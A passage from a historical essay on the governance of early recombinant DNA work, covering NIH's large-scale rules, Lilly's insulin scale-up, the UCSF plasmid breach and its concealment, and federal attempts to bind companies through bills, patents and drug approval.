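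She also rejected the voluntary system. She wrote that industrial self-policing "has never worked" and warned of "a biological Three Mile Island", a reference to the nuclear accident in Pennsylvania the year before. She urged Harris to require companies to comply and noted that RAC had voted for the same thing. That vote complicates the claim that this period was a success for voluntary compliance, because the scientists and lay members who knew the guidelines best, and who were about to judge companies' applications, had at one point preferred to make compliance mandatory.

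NIH staff sent copies of the letter to Fredrickson and Talbot, but NIH did not change course. Eight days later it published the revision that set up the voluntary scheme for companies, and later that year it let Lilly move to 2,000 litres. It responded to some of the concerns about large-scale work, mainly by collecting expert opinion. One of its institutes sponsored a workshop where participants discussed several of the same questions, including what might happen if hormone-making bacteria settled in the human gut and how companies should monitor workers' health. According to Irving Johnson, most participants saw little or no risk. They may well have been right, but a workshop could not replace the experiments the Coalition wanted.

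Concern at the federal workplace-safety agencies also led to a subcommittee on industrial practices, chaired by Gilbert Omenn of the Office of Management and Budget, according to a paper from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The subcommittee asked Lilly for a formal statement, which Irving Johnson wrote with Bernard Davis of Harvard Medical School. It covered the safety of K-12, the reliability of industrial equipment and the training of operators, and Johnson recalled that it was well received. Some of the evidence that reassured the government therefore came from the company seeking permission. NIOSH provided a more independent view when it inspected Lilly's facilities and procedures for large-scale work and published a favourable report.

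### Standards for large cultures

The laboratory containment levels, P1 to P4, were poorly suited to factories, where a tank could be the size of a room and could not be operated inside a safety cabinet. In 1980 NIH published draft recommendations on physical containment for large-scale work. They were not formally part of the guidelines, but companies used them as a model when preparing applications to RAC, so a firm could learn what equipment NIH was likely to accept before it spent money on a plant.

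These recommendations developed into Appendix K, a permanent part of the guidelines that applied to research or production with more than ten litres of living recombinant organisms. Its later form set four levels. Good Large Scale Practice was much the least strict and was for the safest organisms, such as those with a long record of safe industrial use. The other three were large-scale versions of Biosafety Levels 1, 2 and 3, from the scale that had replaced P1 to P4. At Level 1, staff had to grow the culture in a closed vessel, filter or otherwise treat the gas leaving it, and kill the organisms by a proven method before removing the culture fluid. Level 2 added devices to monitor the vessel and stronger protection against leaks, and Level 3 added controls on the surrounding building.

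These rules met much of the Coalition's demand about waste, since at the three numbered levels a company could not pour living culture down the drain. The guidelines did less about workers' health. They required a health surveillance programme only for large-scale work with organisms that needed Level 3 in the laboratory, which would not have covered people growing K-12 to make insulin.

The later guidelines also changed who approved large cultures. In 1979, Lilly had needed RAC's recommendation and Fredrickson's permission. Under the later guidelines, a company's own IBC decided which containment was appropriate and approved the project before it started. RAC no longer had to judge valves and filters, which few of its members knew much about, and companies no longer had to show their plant designs to a committee that met in public. But the change also removed one of the few outside reviews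 of a company's plans before it went ahead, leaving the IBC's outside members as the only people from outside the company who had to see the application.

The ten-litre threshold lasted much longer than the requirement to get NIH's permission to exceed it. NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (1990) record that members discussed a proposed revision of the large-scale rules in October 1990, and the later *Appendix K* still took effect above ten litres. By then, a company could grow a larger culture without NIH's consent, but it had to apply the industrial standards when it did.

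### How much time the limit cost

The insulin project gives a rough measure of how much waiting for NIH delayed a company. The project's dates come from Irving Johnson, except for the drug's approval, which the FDA's medical reviewer wrote about for the Cato Institute.

| Stage | Dates | Approximate months | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin announcement to Lilly's first application to RAC | September 1978 to June 1979 | 9 | 18% |
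| Application to permission for 150 litres | June to October 1979 | 4 | 8% |
| Permission to first clinical trial | October 1979 to July 1980 | 9 | 18% |
| First trial to FDA application | July 1980 to May 1982 | 22 | 45% |
| FDA review | May to October 1982 | 5 | 10% |

The whole process took about 49 months, and Lilly spent about four of them waiting for its first permission. The wait began on some day in June and ended on some day in October, so it lasted between 93 and 152 days, or 6% to 10% of the total. The wait was about as long as the FDA's review and much shorter than the clinical trials.

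The wait probably delayed Lilly by less than four months, because Lilly could keep running ten-litre batches and improving its process while RAC considered the request. The second application could have added to the delay. If it also took four months, and Lilly could do nothing useful in the meantime, the two waits together would make up about 16% of the total. But Lilly probably could do useful work then, since it already had its 150-litre containers.

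The limit may also have discouraged Lilly from starting to scale up sooner. If Lilly would otherwise have begun using larger tanks on the day of the insulin announcement, the limit would have delayed it by 13 months, or about 27% of the total. But this is an extreme case. A manufacturer has to improve the yield and work out how to purify the protein before it builds anything big, and Ross's letter shows that the two companies were still discussing purification that December. Lilly might well have gone from 10 to 150 to 2,000 litres without a limit, because manufacturers normally increase volumes in steps so they can fix problems before they become expensive.

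Lilly's patience is evidence of voluntary compliance, but Lilly had less to lose by waiting than most companies, because it could go on selling insulin from animals during a delay. A small firm with no products, investors to satisfy and a rival close behind would have had a much stronger reason to exceed the limit without waiting.

The limit did not stop Lilly from making human insulin. Lilly had to apply in stages, describe its equipment and let outsiders visit before the largest increase, but by early 1983 it was routinely using 10,000-gallon fermenters. The limit may have stopped other products, since a firm could have given up on a project to avoid revealing its methods to RAC and left no public record. But no company applied for an exception between June 1976 and June 1979, most likely because none had a product ready for large-scale manufacture. The rule began to restrict business only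 when NIH was already relaxing the guidelines. NIH granted both of Lilly's requests, so Lilly never had to choose between obeying a refusal and making its product.

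## Workarounds, breaches and accidents in individual laboratories

By the time Lilly asked for larger tanks in 1979, NIH had already relaxed many of the guidelines, but the scientists who raced to clone the insulin gene in 1977 and 1978 worked under the original rules. Following them could delay the work by months. Genentech changed its scientific plan so that the strictest containment rules would not apply. A group at UCSF used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Walter Gilbert, the Harvard scientist who helped start Biogen, took his experiment to a biological warfare laboratory in Britain.

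### Genentech's synthetic genes

Scientists already knew the order of the amino acids in human insulin. A chemist can use that order and the genetic code to work out a stretch of DNA that would make a bacterium produce the protein, then build that DNA from its units, nucleotides. Insulin has two chains, of 21 and 30 amino acids, and each amino acid takes three nucleotides, so the coding parts of the two artificial genes came to only 153 nucleotide pairs.

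The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for natural human DNA because nobody could be sure what else a fragment taken from human cells would carry into *E. coli*. Many scientists thought that the DNA of higher organisms contained dormant viruses, including some that caused cancer, and a fragment might include part of one. A gene built from chemicals avoided this risk because it contained only the sequence the chemists had assembled.

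According to Yi, Boyer turned to Riggs and Itakura for synthetic genes in February 1977 because he did not want to work in a P4 laboratory and had seen breaches of the rules derail other projects. The first reason is more convincing, because the breach at UCSF had hardly begun to cause trouble that February, and the heads of the laboratory concerned did not learn of it until March. The breach may have strengthened Boyer's decision, but it can hardly explain it. Riggs later recalled that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan".

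Genentech's use of an artificial gene is better described as a safer design that the rule encouraged than as a way of avoiding the rules. Yi's claim that the approach bypassed the guidelines is too strong, because putting the artificial gene into bacteria still counted as recombinant DNA work. Genentech avoided the strictest containment by removing the main hazard that the containment was meant to control. A firm that had extracted the natural gene and called it something else would have avoided the same requirement but left the hazard in place.

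Using an artificial gene was safer in only one respect, though. The bacteria still carried instructions for a human hormone, and Genentech wanted them to make as much of it as possible, so the Coalition for Responsible Genetic Research's worries about human exposure to such bacteria still applied. The guidelines set containment mainly by the source of the DNA, so a company could satisfy them by changing the source without changing the product.

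The method required tedious chemistry. Yansura, who joined Genentech in June 1978 from a university laboratory that specialized in making DNA, came on condition that he would not have to make any more of it. Synthesis was also less practical for larger proteins. Human growth hormone has 191 amino acids, so its gene would have needed nearly four times as many nucleotides as the two insulin genes together. For insulin and somatostatin, however, the workaround put Genentech at little disadvantage, and perhaps none, since the company beat rivals who were trying to use natural genes.

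This makes the case weak evidence that companies will accept losses for safety. Boyer also made the choice while Genentech's experiments were still in his university laboratory, where following the guidelines was not really voluntary. The case is much better evidence that a safety rule can change what a company builds if the rule comes early enough and a safer method is available.

### The uncertified plasmid at UCSF

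Elsewhere at UCSF, William Rutter and Howard Goodman ran a group that was trying to clone the natural rat insulin gene. NIH funded the work, so the group had to follow the guidelines. Cloning mammalian DNA required a plasmid certified by NIH, and by January 1977 NIH had certified only two, pSC101 and pCR1. Rutter later testified that his group had tried pCR1 without success. The group was waiting for one of two better plasmids, pMB9 and pBR322, and preferred pBR322, which Boyer's laboratory had developed.

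Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the federal bioethics commission, gives the fullest account of what followed. It reprints much of a trial judge's opinion from a patent dispute between the university and Lilly. The dispute had brought private notes and letters to light. Lilly had a strong interest in proving misconduct because it hoped to defeat the university's patents, but many of the documents came from the university scientists' own files.

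RAC considered pBR322 in mid-January 1977 and approved it provisionally, pending more data. Boyer, who was in Miami, telephoned the news to his laboratory, and a colleague there telephoned Axel Ullrich, who was doing the insulin cloning. Ullrich told Rutter about the approval, and Rutter let him go ahead without checking. But the guidelines also required the NIH director to certify a plasmid before anyone used it, and he had not done so. Ullrich had come from Germany only six months earlier and apparently did not know the difference between approval and certification. Peter Seeburg, who was cloning rat growth hormone at UCSF, made the same mistake. NIH often announced even its formal decisions by telephone, and ORDA admitted that it was badly short of staff.

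Accounts differ on when the team found out. Cook-Deegan writes in his preface that Ullrich and his colleagues learned of the breach on 1 March, but in the body of the paper he writes that Ullrich had known since a laboratory meeting on 4 February that NIH had not certified pBR322. The judge's opinion resolves the conflict. Ullrich and at least one colleague learned at the February meeting, almost a month before the heads of the laboratory, Goodman and Rutter. William Gartland, who ran ORDA, told Goodman at a conference in Utah on 1 March, and Goodman reportedly told Rutter three days later.

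The work went on after 4 February. The university's biosafety committee later reported that the team made no new clones after that date but continued to grow and examine the ones it had, and that there was no satisfactory explanation for this. The university accepted that experiments continued until at least 3 March, and Ullrich confirmed that he had the insulin gene on 2 March. In the judge's view, an honest mistake had become a knowing violation.

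Rutter then telephoned DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science, in mid-March. He testified that he had planned the conversation "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". They agreed that the group would destroy the clones and that there would be no formal report. So a senior NIH official knew about the breach within weeks, while Gartland's office, which was supposed to receive such reports, apparently knew nothing until September.

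Ullrich destroyed the bacteria but kept the purified DNA. Rutter and Goodman recorded this in identical registered letters that they sent each other on 22 and 25 March, arguing that any danger lay in the living clones, not in the DNA. At the trial, both men said they had changed their minds and destroyed the DNA as well, but the judge did not believe them.

NIH certified the other plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April, and Ullrich repeated the cloning with it. Only 21 days later, Rutter sent *Science* a paper that described the rat insulin gene and named pMB9 as the plasmid. The judge concluded that the published data came from the forbidden experiments. He relied largely on Gilbert, an expert witness who compared the published sequences with Ullrich's notes. The fragments began and ended at the same points in both, although a second round of cloning would normally have produced fragments with different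 ends. Gilbert was not an ideal witness, because he had been a rival in the insulin race, but Ullrich and one of the university's own experts agreed that at least one of the matches was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The UCSF group gained time by not waiting for certification. Ullrich began work with pBR322 around 16 January, about 13 weeks before NIH certified pMB9 and almost 25 weeks before it certified pBR322 itself on 7 July. Even the shorter wait would have been about as long as Lilly's wait for its first large-scale permission in 1979, but Lilly was not racing to publish. Gilbert's laboratory was working on the same gene as the UCSF group, so a 13-week delay could decide who published first.

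The breach probably put nobody in danger. Boyer's laboratory had designed pBR322 to be safer than the plasmids already in use, and tests in May 1977 supported the claim that it was. Ullrich's forbidden experiment was therefore safer than the permitted one he did afterwards. Scientists who think a rule is blocking a safer option will be tempted to ignore it, and here they would have been right about the hazard. But nobody had the test results in January, which is why RAC had asked for more data.

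### The connection with Genentech

In November 1977 Rutter told a Senate subcommittee that commercial interests had not driven the use of pBR322 and that the work had no connection with Genentech. Goodman's notes from March suggest otherwise. He called Lilly on 9 March, a week after Ullrich confirmed the result, and met its staff on 14 March. When someone there asked which plasmid he had used, he replied that he couldn't say.

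Goodman was also talking to Genentech. He met its representatives on 12 March and noted an offer of money for salaries, supplies and equipment, plus shares and paid consulting for himself. The next day he phoned Swanson at home and hinted that his group was bringing the company something very valuable. On 15 March he called Genentech again and wrote: "Problem that in Boyer plasmid. Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

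The notes do not make clear who suggested lying low. Goodman may have been recording advice from Genentech, or only his own thoughts about the call. If he explained the problem to the company, Genentech knew in March 1977 that a laboratory it hoped to work with had broken the guidelines, and it did not make this public, though it had no duty to. Genentech made its insulin from synthetic genes, and nothing in the judge's account shows the company itself using an uncertified plasmid. But the judge found that commercial interests closely tied to Genentech drove the group's continued use of the results.

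A reporter who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory in this period described young scientists competing intensely to clone the insulin gene. She wrote, in a passage that Yi quotes, that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". This was one outsider's impression, and people who joke about not knowing the rules may still follow them. But Genentech had paid for insulin research in that laboratory, and a careless attitude to the rules there makes Ullrich's misunderstanding easier to believe.

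### What Genentech's scientists remembered

The main evidence of later practice inside Genentech comes from its scientists. Yansura arrived when the original guidelines were still in force and was soon working on human insulin. He also worked on a vaccine for foot-and-mouth disease, a serious disease of cattle, and spent short periods on Plum Island, a high-containment government laboratory off Long Island, because all research with the live virus had to take place there. Genentech's willingness to send staff across the country to meet this requirement is little evidence of how it treated rules it was free to ignore, because the requirement was compulsory.

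Riggs, who worked for the City of Hope hospital and not for Genentech, gave the most useful recollection because he described a decision that the controversy had changed. General memories of having followed the guidelines are less useful, because a scientist looking back after twenty years knows that the feared epidemics never happened and may not remember which precautions the laboratory took.

The circumstances of the interviews also call for some caution. The University of California recorded Yansura's in 2001 and 2002, in a series that Genentech helped fund. The university sent transcripts of the Genentech-supported interviews to the company's legal department, which had requested no changes by the time Yansura's was published. Genentech also asked the interviewer to postpone discussing growth hormone until a trial involving City of Hope had ended. This doesn't show that Yansura held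 anything back, but scientists were unlikely to volunteer a previously unknown breach in a transcript that their employer's lawyers would read.

### Gilbert's experiment in Britain

Gilbert was also trying to clone the human insulin gene, and the guidelines required a P4 laboratory for it. He could not build one at Harvard because Cambridge had banned P4 work within the city in 1977. Harvard's less secure P3 laboratory was still unfinished, and its biologists had to borrow space at other institutions. Scheffler (*Asilomar Goes Underground*, 2025) writes that Gilbert feared the city's rules would delay him and used his connections through Biogen to do the cloning at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research centre.

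Harvard faced the city council in the Cambridge controversy of 1976. Yi writes that Biogen was caught up in it, but the company did not exist until 1978. Biogen gave Gilbert a way around a local restriction on his university.

Gilbert stayed within the NIH guidelines when he went abroad. His experiment required P4 containment, so he moved it, at considerable inconvenience, to Porton Down, which had a P4 facility. This also kept the work out of Cambridge, where residents had decided that they did not want P4 research near their homes.

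The move still shows how a company could weaken the effect of a local rule. The ban made Gilbert move the experiment, but it did not make him drop it or switch to a safer method, as the P4 requirement had done with Boyer. According to Scheffler, Biogen spread its laboratories over several countries so that no single city or government could hold it back. If Britain had required less containment than NIH, the same arrangement could have allowed a less safe experiment.

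No regulator penalized Gilbert, and he had no breach to report, but following the containment rules put him at a disadvantage. Yi credits his work in Britain only with rat genes, while Genentech announced human insulin in September 1978. Boyer's response to the same P4 requirement was both faster and safer than Gilbert's.

### Biogen's spill and the rooftop test

By 1982 Biogen had a laboratory in Cambridge, where the city had made the NIH guidelines compulsory. On 4 June a technician there poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, although the company had assured the city that it would sterilize its waste before releasing it into the sewers.

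Five gallons is about 19 litres, nearly twice the ten-litre limit, though the culture may have come from several smaller batches. If it was dense and still alive, it contained roughly 2 × 10^13 bacteria, about ten billion times as many as would escape from a 2,000-litre fermenter that leaked one cell in a trillion.

Biogen told the public that the spilled bacteria were not dangerous, which was probably true, but its president still had to take water samples from nearby sewer drains and answer hard questions from city officials. At the time, Biogen was negotiating with the city over a plant that would grow bacteria at a hundred times the permitted scale. Scheffler writes that the spill threatened to derail the expansion, but the pilot plant opened about a year later. The main consequences for the company were embarrassment and some anxious work.

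Biogen's managers had good reason to avoid a spill while they were asking the city for a favour, but their technician either didn't know the procedure or made a mistake. A company can sincerely intend to comply and still fail if it does not train and supervise the people who handle the bacteria.

Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company in Oakland, California, made a more deliberate release. It had engineered a common leaf bacterium by removing a gene for a protein that helps ice form, and it hoped to spray the altered strain on crops to protect them from frost. In 1985, before the company had government permission for any outdoor test, its scientists injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its building to find out whether the strain would harm the trees.

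In addition to the NIH ban on releasing engineered organisms, the company now had to follow the rules of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had authority over the product as a pesticide and had to approve any outdoor test of the bacteria. In November 1985 the agency granted a permit for a trial on strawberry plants. The rooftop test became public early the next year. The company argued that bacteria injected under the bark were contained, but the EPA disagreed. In March 1986 it suspended the permit and fined the company $20,000, later reduced to $13,000.

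The fine was small for a firm with investors and a product to sell. Losing the permit did more harm because it delayed the company's field trial until April 1987. The EPA could impose that delay because the company needed its permission to run the trial. NIH had no such power over most private firms.

### How breaches came to light

The UCSF breach came out slowly and mostly by accident. In May 1977 David Martin, who chaired the university's biosafety committee, heard rumours that had started with a technician in Rutter's laboratory. He raised the matter at a committee meeting on 3 June, but the members did not learn enough to realize that anyone had broken the rules, and nobody told ORDA. On 9 September Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, telephoned Gartland with questions. Wade's article appeared three weeks later, almost eight months after the laboratory meeting at which Ullrich learned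 that pBR322 was not certified.

The group's speed had also made other scientists suspicious. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that people in the field were asking how the California group had finished so quickly under such strict rules, when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar experiments. Rivals who know how long an experiment should take can notice a breach that an official would miss. But they can do so only once the work is published, and a company may keep its methods secret for years.

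The investigations at UCSF and NIH ended without further action. The first serious legal penalty came in December 1995, when the judge in the Lilly case held that the university could not enforce the patent based on its rat insulin work because it had concealed the use of pBR322. The Federal Circuit reversed that part of the decision in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997). The university still lost the patent's main claims on unrelated grounds, because it had described only the DNA for rat insulin but claimed the human version too.

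NIH treated Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, much more harshly than the UCSF group. In July 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the approvals he needed at home. Rumours spread among blood specialists and reached an NIH scientist, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. Cline resigned as chair of his department, and NIH ended several of his grants. He fared worse largely because he had also broken the rules that protect human subjects.

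In another case, the Environmental Defense Fund used the Freedom of Information Act to ask about the work of Charles Thomas, a critic of the guidelines at Harvard Medical School, and learned that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. NIH held up his recombinant DNA research for five months before investigators cleared him. They found no unsafe work, only muddled paperwork for which NIH, Harvard and Thomas shared the blame. A campaign group could not have checked a company without NIH funding in this way, because there would have been no grant file to request.

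Cook-Deegan counts two known violations in federally funded research, the UCSF cloning and Cline's experiments. He knows of none during the earlier voluntary deferral. These counts include only breaches that became known. Two known cases would imply about four breaches in total if half became known, or about forty if one in twenty did. Nobody measured that fraction, and it was probably lower in companies, where outsiders had fewer records to inspect and employees often owned shares.

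The concealment may also have affected legislation. In March 1977, when Rutter and Stetten agreed not to make a formal report, Congress was considering bills to regulate all recombinant DNA research, and many people expected one to pass. Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach that spring might have led to stricter legislation, although he allows that an open and prompt admission might have increased confidence in the system. By the time Wade's article appeared, such a law had begun to look less likely.

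## Federal pressure on companies: bills, patents and drug approval

In the spring of 1977, many people expected a law that would make the NIH guidelines, or something stricter, binding on companies. Congress never passed it, but for about two years any firm working with recombinant DNA had to allow for the chance that compliance would soon become mandatory. Federal officials also tried to use patents and permission to sell drugs, both of which companies wanted, as leverage. A company may comply without a legal duty because it fears a law or needs a regulator's approval, but its compliance is then weaker evidence of what companies do when the government leaves them alone.

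### Bills in Congress

The interagency committee under Fredrickson had found no existing law that clearly covered all private research, and the agencies' lawyers agreed that the president could not close the gap by executive order. On 15 March 1977 the committee recommended a new statute in an interim report to Joseph Califano, secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), the department that included NIH. The committee wanted the law to cover production as well as research, because it was hard to tell where research ended and pilot production began.

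Califano's department drafted a bill along these lines, and Senator Kennedy introduced it on 1 April as S. 1217. HEW's *Information Item No. 51*, a circular to universities from the department's patent lawyer, Norman Latker, reprinted the text. With a few exceptions, nobody could have produced or possessed recombinant DNA unless:

- the work complied with federal safety standards;
- it took place in a facility with a federal licence;
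- it was part of a project registered with the government.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, HEW would have had to issue the NIH guidelines, with any changes it thought necessary, as interim standards. It would then have had a year to issue permanent ones. Inspectors could have entered a company's laboratory at reasonable times, examined anything they had good reason to think involved recombinant DNA, and taken samples. Companies would have had to keep records for the government, including staff medical records. HEW could have suspended or revoked the licence of a facility that gave false information, broke the terms of its licence or refused an inspection.

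The bill would also have protected employees. A worker fired for helping to enforce the law could have complained to the Secretary of Labor within 30 days. This might have been one of the bill's more useful provisions, since the breach at UCSF came to light partly because a technician talked about it.

The bill's registration requirement probably worried companies most. A company would have had to describe each project to the government before starting it, and the bill had no special protection for that information. Latker warned that the Freedom of Information Act would therefore decide what the public could see. Two federal advisory bodies had already concluded that the Act's exemption for trade secrets gave unpredictable protection. Kennedy was not obviously on the companies' side. When he introduced the bill, he asked whether the public had a right to know who was doing this research,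 where, and under what conditions. He also asked whether the government should limit the number of laboratories at the highest level of containment.

An earlier draft of Kennedy's bill would have gone further. According to NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977), it contained sections, dropped from later versions, that were based on government ownership of recombinant DNA inventions. If those sections had covered privately funded work, they would have taken away much of what Genentech's investors were paying for.

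Following the guidelines voluntarily was much less burdensome than complying with S. 1217 would have been. A firm could adopt the containment levels without registering its projects, admitting inspectors or risking the loss of a licence. Companies therefore had a good reason to behave in a way that made a law look unnecessary.

The best evidence that companies took the prospect of a law seriously predates the bills. In September 1976 NIH wrote to Lilly, Cetus, Merck and other firms asking how it should handle patents on recombinant DNA. A number of the industrial replies pointed out that legislation, or some form of administrative regulation, would eventually have to cover both public and private research. A firm that expects binding rules has reason to build its laboratory to the likely standard, since rebuilding later would cost more. But these firms were writing to the agency whose guidelines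 they might soon have to follow, so they had reason to sound cooperative. The replies show what the firms expected, but inferring from that what they did in their laboratories takes some guesswork.

In Fredrickson's account, university scientists did more than companies to stop the bills. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties, and over the next few weeks they stopped being indifferent. Kennedy then revised S. 1217 radically, and scientific organizations appealed to Congress against it and the other bills. According to Yi, Cohen was heavily involved in the opposition. A Senate committee reported on S. 1217 in July 1977, but on 26 October Senator Robert Byrd, the majority leader, had it set aside on the Senate calendar, and it never reached a vote. The bill was set aside even though *Science* had already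 published its article on scientists' breach of the rules at UCSF.

The main House bill, H.R. 11192, was introduced on 28 February 1978 in another attempt to regulate recombinant DNA nationally. NIH expected any such law to make the containment standards compulsory for everyone who did or paid for the work. Johnson's chronology shows that two House committees reported on the bill, in March and April, each with dissenting views. The bill never reached the House floor.

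Stevenson's bill of January 1980, S. 2234, would only have required companies to notify HEW of their genetic engineering research and its applications, but it did not become law either. Opponents of even a duty to notify could simply point to NIH's new voluntary scheme.

The threat of a law was therefore strongest from February 1977 to about mid-1978. After the NIH revised the guidelines that December, Fredrickson wrote that attempts to legislate "need not be revived soon". Companies' good behaviour may have helped stop the bills, but scientists' opposition and the growing belief that the risks were small probably mattered more. Companies could benefit from that opposition whether or not they had behaved well.

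### Faster patents in return for compliance

On 13 January 1977, a week before President Ford left office, the Department of Commerce published an order offering faster patent processing to inventors who certified compliance. Applicants had to state that any experiments followed the NIH guidelines, including future amendments. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* estimated that this could save as much as six months of waiting. The examination would be just as strict.

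Applicants could depart from the guidelines if they considered it essential to protect proprietary information or patent rights and explained why. Commerce officials added this exception because the guidelines required researchers to tell the government about their work, and the law did not adequately protect what private researchers disclosed. If the government released a company's plans, that could count as publication. Publication before filing destroyed any right to a patent in most foreign countries, while in the United States the inventor had one year after publication to file.

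The officials expected nearly all inventors to turn down the offer if it required full compliance. They also feared that the one-year limit would make companies hurry their experiments, even though the measure was meant to improve safety.

The exception was narrow. It covered only the duty to disclose, and a company would have struggled to argue that using a P2 laboratory where the guidelines called for P3 was essential to protect a patent. The larger weakness was that the order relied on the applicant's own statement. It did not provide for anyone to visit the laboratory, and patent examiners had no particular expertise in containment.

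The reward was also modest. American patents then lasted 17 years from grant, so a patent granted six months early expired six months early. For a drug that would take years to reach patients, the last six months of protection could easily be worth more than the first six. An early grant also let rivals read about the invention sooner. The offer would have suited a young firm that wanted a patent to show investors, but Lilly had little reason to care about it.

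The order caused political trouble almost immediately. Some people thought its exception exempted private researchers from the guidelines, and Commerce had to explain that the guidelines had never legally bound them. Members of Congress objected. Califano asked the new commerce secretary, Juanita Kreps, to withdraw the order until the interagency committee had reviewed it. There is no sign that any company changed its laboratory practice to get a faster patent, and the order offered so little that such a change would be surprising.

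Commerce officials did identify a problem that NIH later tried to solve, which was how to protect companies' secrets. They suggested separate guidelines for private research, with the same disclosures but better protection for secrets. The voluntary scheme of 1980 partly matched this proposal. It kept the same safety standards and added terms for handling commercial information.

### The Cohen–Boyer licence

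Another patent, which Stanford had applied for in November 1974, seemed to offer more control. It would cover the basic method of joining and copying DNA, with Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. If the Patent Office granted it, nearly every company in the field would need a licence, and Stanford could write safety requirements into the terms. At a symposium at MIT in June 1976, someone asked whether anyone was patenting DNA cloning. Cohen replied that Stanford intended to require industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines, and that the patent would allow the university to ensure safety.

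Stanford was much less confident in private. About four weeks before the symposium, Niels Reimers, who ran the university's technology licensing office, wrote a confidential draft, *Licensing Plan* (Reimers, 1976). He thought licensing would do something to discourage dangerous commercial research, because a company would be unwise to spend heavily on a hazardous product if it might not get the rights to sell it. But Stanford could not "legislate morality", stop a licensee from doing hazardous research or prevent an accident. He proposed that, before getting a licence, each company show that it understood the hazards and agree to take appropriate precautions. This was weaker than the requirement that Cohen described to his colleagues.

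The draft also listed the university's objectives, including minimizing controversy over the hazards. Reimers worried that if somebody created a dangerous organism, the public would blame Stanford for profiting from the technology, even if its licences had nothing to do with the accident. A safety clause could help with that problem even if it didn't change a company's laboratory practices.

On 18 June, Robert Rosenzweig, Stanford's vice president for public affairs, wrote to Fredrickson to ask for NIH's views (Stanford University, 1976). The university had already talked to a prospective licensee and expected to make binding decisions within months. NIH had a say because it had helped pay for the research, and its parent department had an agreement with Stanford that let the university own the resulting inventions on certain conditions.

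Fredrickson consulted widely on five options. NIH could discourage universities from patenting recombinant DNA, ask them to give their patents to the public, or take over the inventions itself. It could also let universities keep the patents but require federal approval of all their licences, or only of exclusive ones, and compliance could be a condition. No one who replied wanted universities to give the patents away. Four members of RAC were among those who favoured federal ownership.

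Respondents generally supported using licences to extend the guidelines to industry. Companies had reservations about mandatory compliance, but most found the use of patents for this purpose acceptable. They thought that the guidelines would need changes to suit industry, and that administering them through patents would take considerable thought. Several respondents thought the idea was awkward at best and useful only as a temporary measure.

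NIH agreed that patent agreements were not an adequate substitute for a law, but proposed wording that would commit licensees to following the containment standards whenever they produced or used recombinant DNA under the licence. This covered the core of the guidelines, though apparently not their procedures for committee review. On 2 March 1978 Fredrickson told Stanford that universities should, for the time being, keep handling these inventions under their existing agreements.

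Stanford then weakened the clause. In a 1997 interview with Hughes, *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents*, Reimers recalled that he had first written a mandatory clause, under which companies would follow the guidelines and send NIH or HEW evidence of compliance. NIH did not want to be an enforcement agency, so Stanford changed the clause to satisfy it. As he remembered it, the final licence said roughly that companies would make efforts to follow the guidelines.

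He was looking back about twenty years and remembered the wording only vaguely, but the story fits Fredrickson's repeated statements that NIH should not police laboratories. It is also compatible with NIH's earlier wording, because NIH could be happy for a licence to require compliance without wanting companies to send it the proof. But without somebody to examine the proof, Stanford would have had to judge containment in its licensees' laboratories itself, and its licensing office was not set up for that.

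Even a strict clause requiring compliance would have come too late for the years that matter most. The Patent Office granted the first Cohen–Boyer patent in December 1980, and Stanford could not sue anyone for infringement before then. About seven months later, NIH exempted most research using E. coli K-12, and after that a promise to follow the guidelines required very little of a licensee.

The clause may not have applied to most laboratory work either. NIH believed that anyone could use a patented invention for research without infringing the patent, though this was probably wrong for companies doing research to develop a product for sale. If NIH was right, a firm needed a licence only when it moved towards production, not for the earlier research that the containment levels mainly dealt with.

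Stanford did have bargaining power. According to Reimers and Hughes, Swanson and Kiley asked early on for an exclusive licence covering all polypeptides, the class of molecules that includes insulin, but Reimers refused because he wanted many companies to use the method. He set the royalty on final products at only half a percent so that paying would be easier than fighting, and hired a formidable law firm in case companies fought anyway. Kiley later told him that the message had been to take a licence or "get your socks sued off".

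These threats were about royalties, though. Nobody seems to have reported a case in which Stanford withdrew a company's licence for breaching the guidelines. Refusing a company on safety grounds would have cost the university royalties and perhaps started an argument about containment that it was poorly placed to win.

Yi notes Stanford's claim that the patent would help control how people used the technology, but finds little evidence that anyone effectively regulated it. His main example is the UCSF breach, which took place in an NIH-funded laboratory in 1977, almost four years before the patent existed, so it does not directly test the licence. The breach still makes Stanford's claim less credible, because the University of California was to share the royalties equally with Stanford, and its own scientists had broken the rules that the licence was supposed to spread.

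The history of the licence supports Yi's conclusion better than his example does. The man in charge of licensing doubted from the start that the licence could control hazardous research, and he told NIH that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists. NIH, which wrote the guidelines, would not check compliance. Perhaps some companies were more careful because of the clause, but that would have been their choice, and the patent gave them little reason to fear the consequences of ignoring it.

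### Drug approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had much more power over drug companies. As the Commerce paper pointed out, a patent does not permit its owner to sell anything, and new drugs often received patents long before the FDA allowed their sale. Genentech and Lilly could not sell bacterial insulin in the United States without the agency's approval, whether or not they followed the NIH guidelines.

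On 22 December 1978, the day NIH published its revised guidelines, the FDA announced that it intended to propose regulations for recombinant DNA. This was part of Califano's broader plan for the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private research. Fredrickson thought the plan was helpful in exploring an alternative to a new law. HEW was turning to the FDA, which already controlled access to the drug market, at about the time that Congress was losing interest in legislation.

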